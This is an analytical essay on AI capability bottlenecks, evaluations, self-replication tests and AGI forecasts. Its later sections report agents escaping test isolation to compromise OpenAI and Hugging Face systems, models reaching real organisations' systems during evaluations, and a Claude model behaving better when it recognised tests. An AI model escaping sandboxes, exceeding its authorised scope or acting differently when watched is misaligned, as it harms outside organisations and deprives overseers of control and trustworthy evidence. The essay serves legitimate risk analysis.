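A model can speed up research by that much without being able to replace a researcher. As in the toy economy of opinion pieces and buildings, speeding up part of the work is enough. If AI did 47% of the work instantly, research would go 1/0.53 ≈ 1.9 times as fast, even if the model couldn't do the other 53% and so failed any test of full substitution. Evidence that a model can't replace researchers is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't dramatically speed up research. The speed-up is what matters for how soon more dangerous models arrive.

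According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. In February 2026 the company began publishing separate risk reports, planned for every three to six months, that cover more than the models' properties.

Safeguards can also differ between two versions of the same product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The same capability rating applies to both, but the risk depends on who can use the capability and under what controls.

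### Self-replication, one component at a time

A model that could copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control would be very hard to shut down. The UK AI Security Institute separately tests whether a model can obtain its own weights, obtain computing power, copy itself onto it and keep access, all in simplified and controlled settings. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

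The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the institute's 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models were above 60%. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

An average success rate can hide a large weakness. Suppose a model succeeds at four successive stages of a process 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% of the time. The average is 60%, but if the stages are independent, the model completes the whole process only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 6.5% of the time. That is reassuring if the model has one attempt, but with 20 independent attempts it has about a 74% chance of succeeding at least once, unless somebody notices an early failure and stops the model.

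The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they would have to complete several actions in a row without being detected, and the tests were simpler than the real tasks. It also found no evidence that models were trying to replicate spontaneously. However, the results are more than a year old, and models have since improved considerably at the kind of long, technical work they struggled with in the tests.

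### What the documents test and what they assume

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which helps developers show they comply with the AI Act, takes a broader approach. Alongside weapons-related and cyber capabilities, it asks developers to consider whether a model can act autonomously, plan over long periods, learn new tasks, evade human oversight, replicate itself, automate AI research, process several kinds of input, use tools and control physical systems. It lists these as possible sources of risk and doesn't set a pass mark for each.

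| Assessment | Perception | Generalisation | Language comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Astra's cyber capabilities | Hardly needed, since code is text | Tested with recent and previously unknown flaws | Assumed |
| Anthropic on weapons | A person in the laboratory can supply it | Reflected in the separate level for novel weapons | Assumed |
| UK institute on self-replication | Needed for some tasks, but not scored separately | Part of the tasks, but not scored separately | Assumed |
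| EU Code of Practice | Listed, as processing several kinds of input | Listed, as learning new tasks | Not listed separately |

The assumption about comprehension is mostly harmless when measuring what a model can do, because a model that misunderstood the task would usually fail it. The assumption matters more for safeguards. A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises the request as harmful, and Bengio and colleagues note that some harmful tasks can be split into parts that each look innocent. Similarly, to stay within its authorised scope, an agent has to work out where that scope ends. A capability test can show that a model understands code extremely well without showing how well it understands the limits on what it may do.

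### Forecasts and the time left to prepare

Beliefs about bottlenecks also affect judgements of risk by changing forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive. Someone who expects a bottleneck to last will predict a later arrival, and will usually conclude that there is more time to develop safeguards.

Whether bottlenecks are solved independently or together can greatly change a forecast. Suppose advanced AI requires solving three bottlenecks, each with a 50% chance of being solved by 2032 and an 80% chance by 2040. If they are independent, the chance that all three are solved is 0.5³ = 12.5% by 2032 and 0.8³ ≈ 51% by 2040. If one advance, such as larger training runs, would solve all three together, the chance is 50% by 2032. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the probabilities for each bottleneck and still give median dates about eight years apart.

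The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for a group of forecasters with strong track records was 2047. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving would be later than 2050, because a 50% chance overall corresponds to a 62.5% chance (0.5/0.8) if AGI arrives before 2100.

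The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses several milestones. An important early one is an AI that could replace all the coders at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have put their median forecast for this within a few years of 2030. They also forecast when AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive work, which is closer to the institute's definition.

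Comparing 2030 with 2050 directly would exaggerate the disagreement, because one date is for coding, where a program can check much of the work, while the other uses the institute's definition and so depends on the slowest non-physical occupation. Neither date depends much on physical perception. The main disagreement is over what happens after coding is automated. The AI Futures Project expects automated coding to speed up AI research and help remove the remaining bottlenecks. Someone who thinks AI research is limited by experiments, judgement or real-world data will expect a longer delay before those bottlenecks are removed.

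Worries about short timelines grew sharply in late 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people expected AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as soon as the following summer, but they argue that giving up on policy would be a mistake.

A late forecast for AGI is also a poor guide to harms that need only some of its abilities. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity without matching professionals in every office job. A government that had postponed its preparations because it expected AGI in 2050 would have been unprepared for Astra's cyber capabilities in 2026.

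### When a weakness lowers risk and when it raises it

A weakness that counts as protection in the inability argument can be a hazard when an agent has a legitimate job. Suppose the vaccine warehouse uses an agent to monitor its cooling. If the agent misreads a temperature display, it may ruin the vaccines without any harmful aim.

Take some invented figures, in which an accident costs one million euros and better perception makes the agent more competent at everything it attempts.

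| | Weak perception | Strong perception |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accidental thaw in a year | 4% | 0.4% |
| Chance that the agent pursues a harmful end | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it succeeds if it does | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of deliberate damage | 0.01% | 0.08% |

Better perception cuts the expected cost of accidents from 40,000 to 4,000 euros a year, a saving of 36,000. It also raises the chance of deliberate damage by 0.07 percentage points. The two effects balance if deliberate damage would cost about 51 million euros (36,000 / 0.0007). If the agent could destroy at most 20 million euros' worth of vaccines, better perception would lower the total expected loss. If the agent had access to other stores and could do a billion euros of damage, better perception would raise the total expected loss from 140,000 to 804,000 euros.

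The result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure, which nobody knows how to estimate for a real system. If it were 1%, the break-even point would be about five million euros. People with different estimates of how likely AI systems are to pursue harmful ends can therefore disagree about whether the same improvement in perception is good news.

Better language comprehension can also reduce some risks and increase others. An agent that correctly understands an instruction to delete "old drafts" won't delete a contract by mistake. But a model that understands its situation well may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research saw so much of this in one Claude model that it concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

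Bengio and colleagues regard AI systems as hardest to control when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, three properties whose initials spell AGI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor highly intelligent. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be both autonomous and intelligent, but they consider its loss-of-control risk negligible because it could only drive.

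The example of the car shows why a judgement of risk must specify the type of risk. The car is too narrow to escape human control, but it can still hit someone, as the driverless taxi in San Francisco did. Its narrowness could even contribute to such a crash if it meets a situation that its training didn't cover.

Developers can also limit a system deliberately. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting how an agent can affect the outside world, removing knowledge of particular dangerous subjects, and using less capable models for simple jobs. Unlike an accidental weakness, a deliberate limit won't disappear just because the next model is more capable. But deliberate limits can still fail. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge are still unreliable, because further training can often restore it. In 2026, isolating an agent from the outside world also proved less dependable than developers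 had assumed.

### What limited the harm in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' cyber abilities with some safeguards reduced, to measure the full risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly.

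The harm was far from catastrophic. That could be because the agents couldn't do more, because they weren't trying to, or because people stopped them. These explanations have very different implications for the next, more capable model.

The agents' lack of physical perception made no difference because everything happened on computers. Weak generalisation did not keep them inside the test either, because they coped with real systems well enough to compromise them. METR investigated the OpenAI incident and found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation was scored. If so, the agents' purpose at least partly limited the damage, and equally skilled agents with a more destructive purpose might have caused more. Hugging Face and OpenAI also detected the attack and moved to contain it.

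The agents may still have had a relevant bottleneck. They might have been unable to keep their access for long, or might have failed against better-defended systems. An incident, like a test, gives only a lower bound on what agents can do, because it shows only what they did. But the argument that these agents were unable to cause worse harm requires evidence that a specific missing capability stopped them, and a small amount of damage isn't such evidence.

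It is also unclear whether these incidents count as accidents or misalignment. As with the shared file on the cloud drive, a model may have misunderstood the limit, for instance by mistaking a real organisation for a practice target, or it may have understood the limit and gone ahead anyway.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The change was a response to how models had behaved rather than to a new capability test result. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But developers will keep testing models with reduced safeguards to find out what the models can do, and during those tests everyone else depends on the isolation of the test environment.

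### Whether current limits are reassuring

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, describes a wide range of views on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe. Bengio and colleagues cite the report for the judgement that current AI systems still lack the capabilities for a loss of control, although evidence of the relevant abilities is growing.

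People who find current limits reassuring can argue that a catastrophe requires a long chain of successes. An agent would have to escape, obtain resources, avoid detection and resist attempts to stop it, and an agent that is unreliable at long tasks would probably fail at one of these steps. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even an enormous disaster is not extinction, since people are widely dispersed and could adapt. This argument is strongest against scenarios in which one system has to do everything alone and unnoticed.

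People who aren't reassured accept many of the same facts but doubt that the limits will last, or that anyone will know when they are gone. OpenAI's statements about Astra support the concern that limits can disappear quickly, as only 25 days passed between "cannot rule out" and the Critical designation. The company had some warning and used it to delay parts of the model's development while it strengthened safeguards. A developer that tested less often, or was less willing to delay, could have lost that time to prepare.

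Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would postpone the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

Much of the disagreement is about what to do when a model fails a capability test. Someone who expects abilities to improve gradually can take a clear failure as grounds to continue until the next test. Someone who expects sudden jumps, or suspects that the test missed something, will want safeguards in place while the model is still failing. Those early safeguards are more likely to be wasted effort if the capability never arrives, but waiting for a positive result means they must be put in place between that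 result and the first serious attempt to use the capability.
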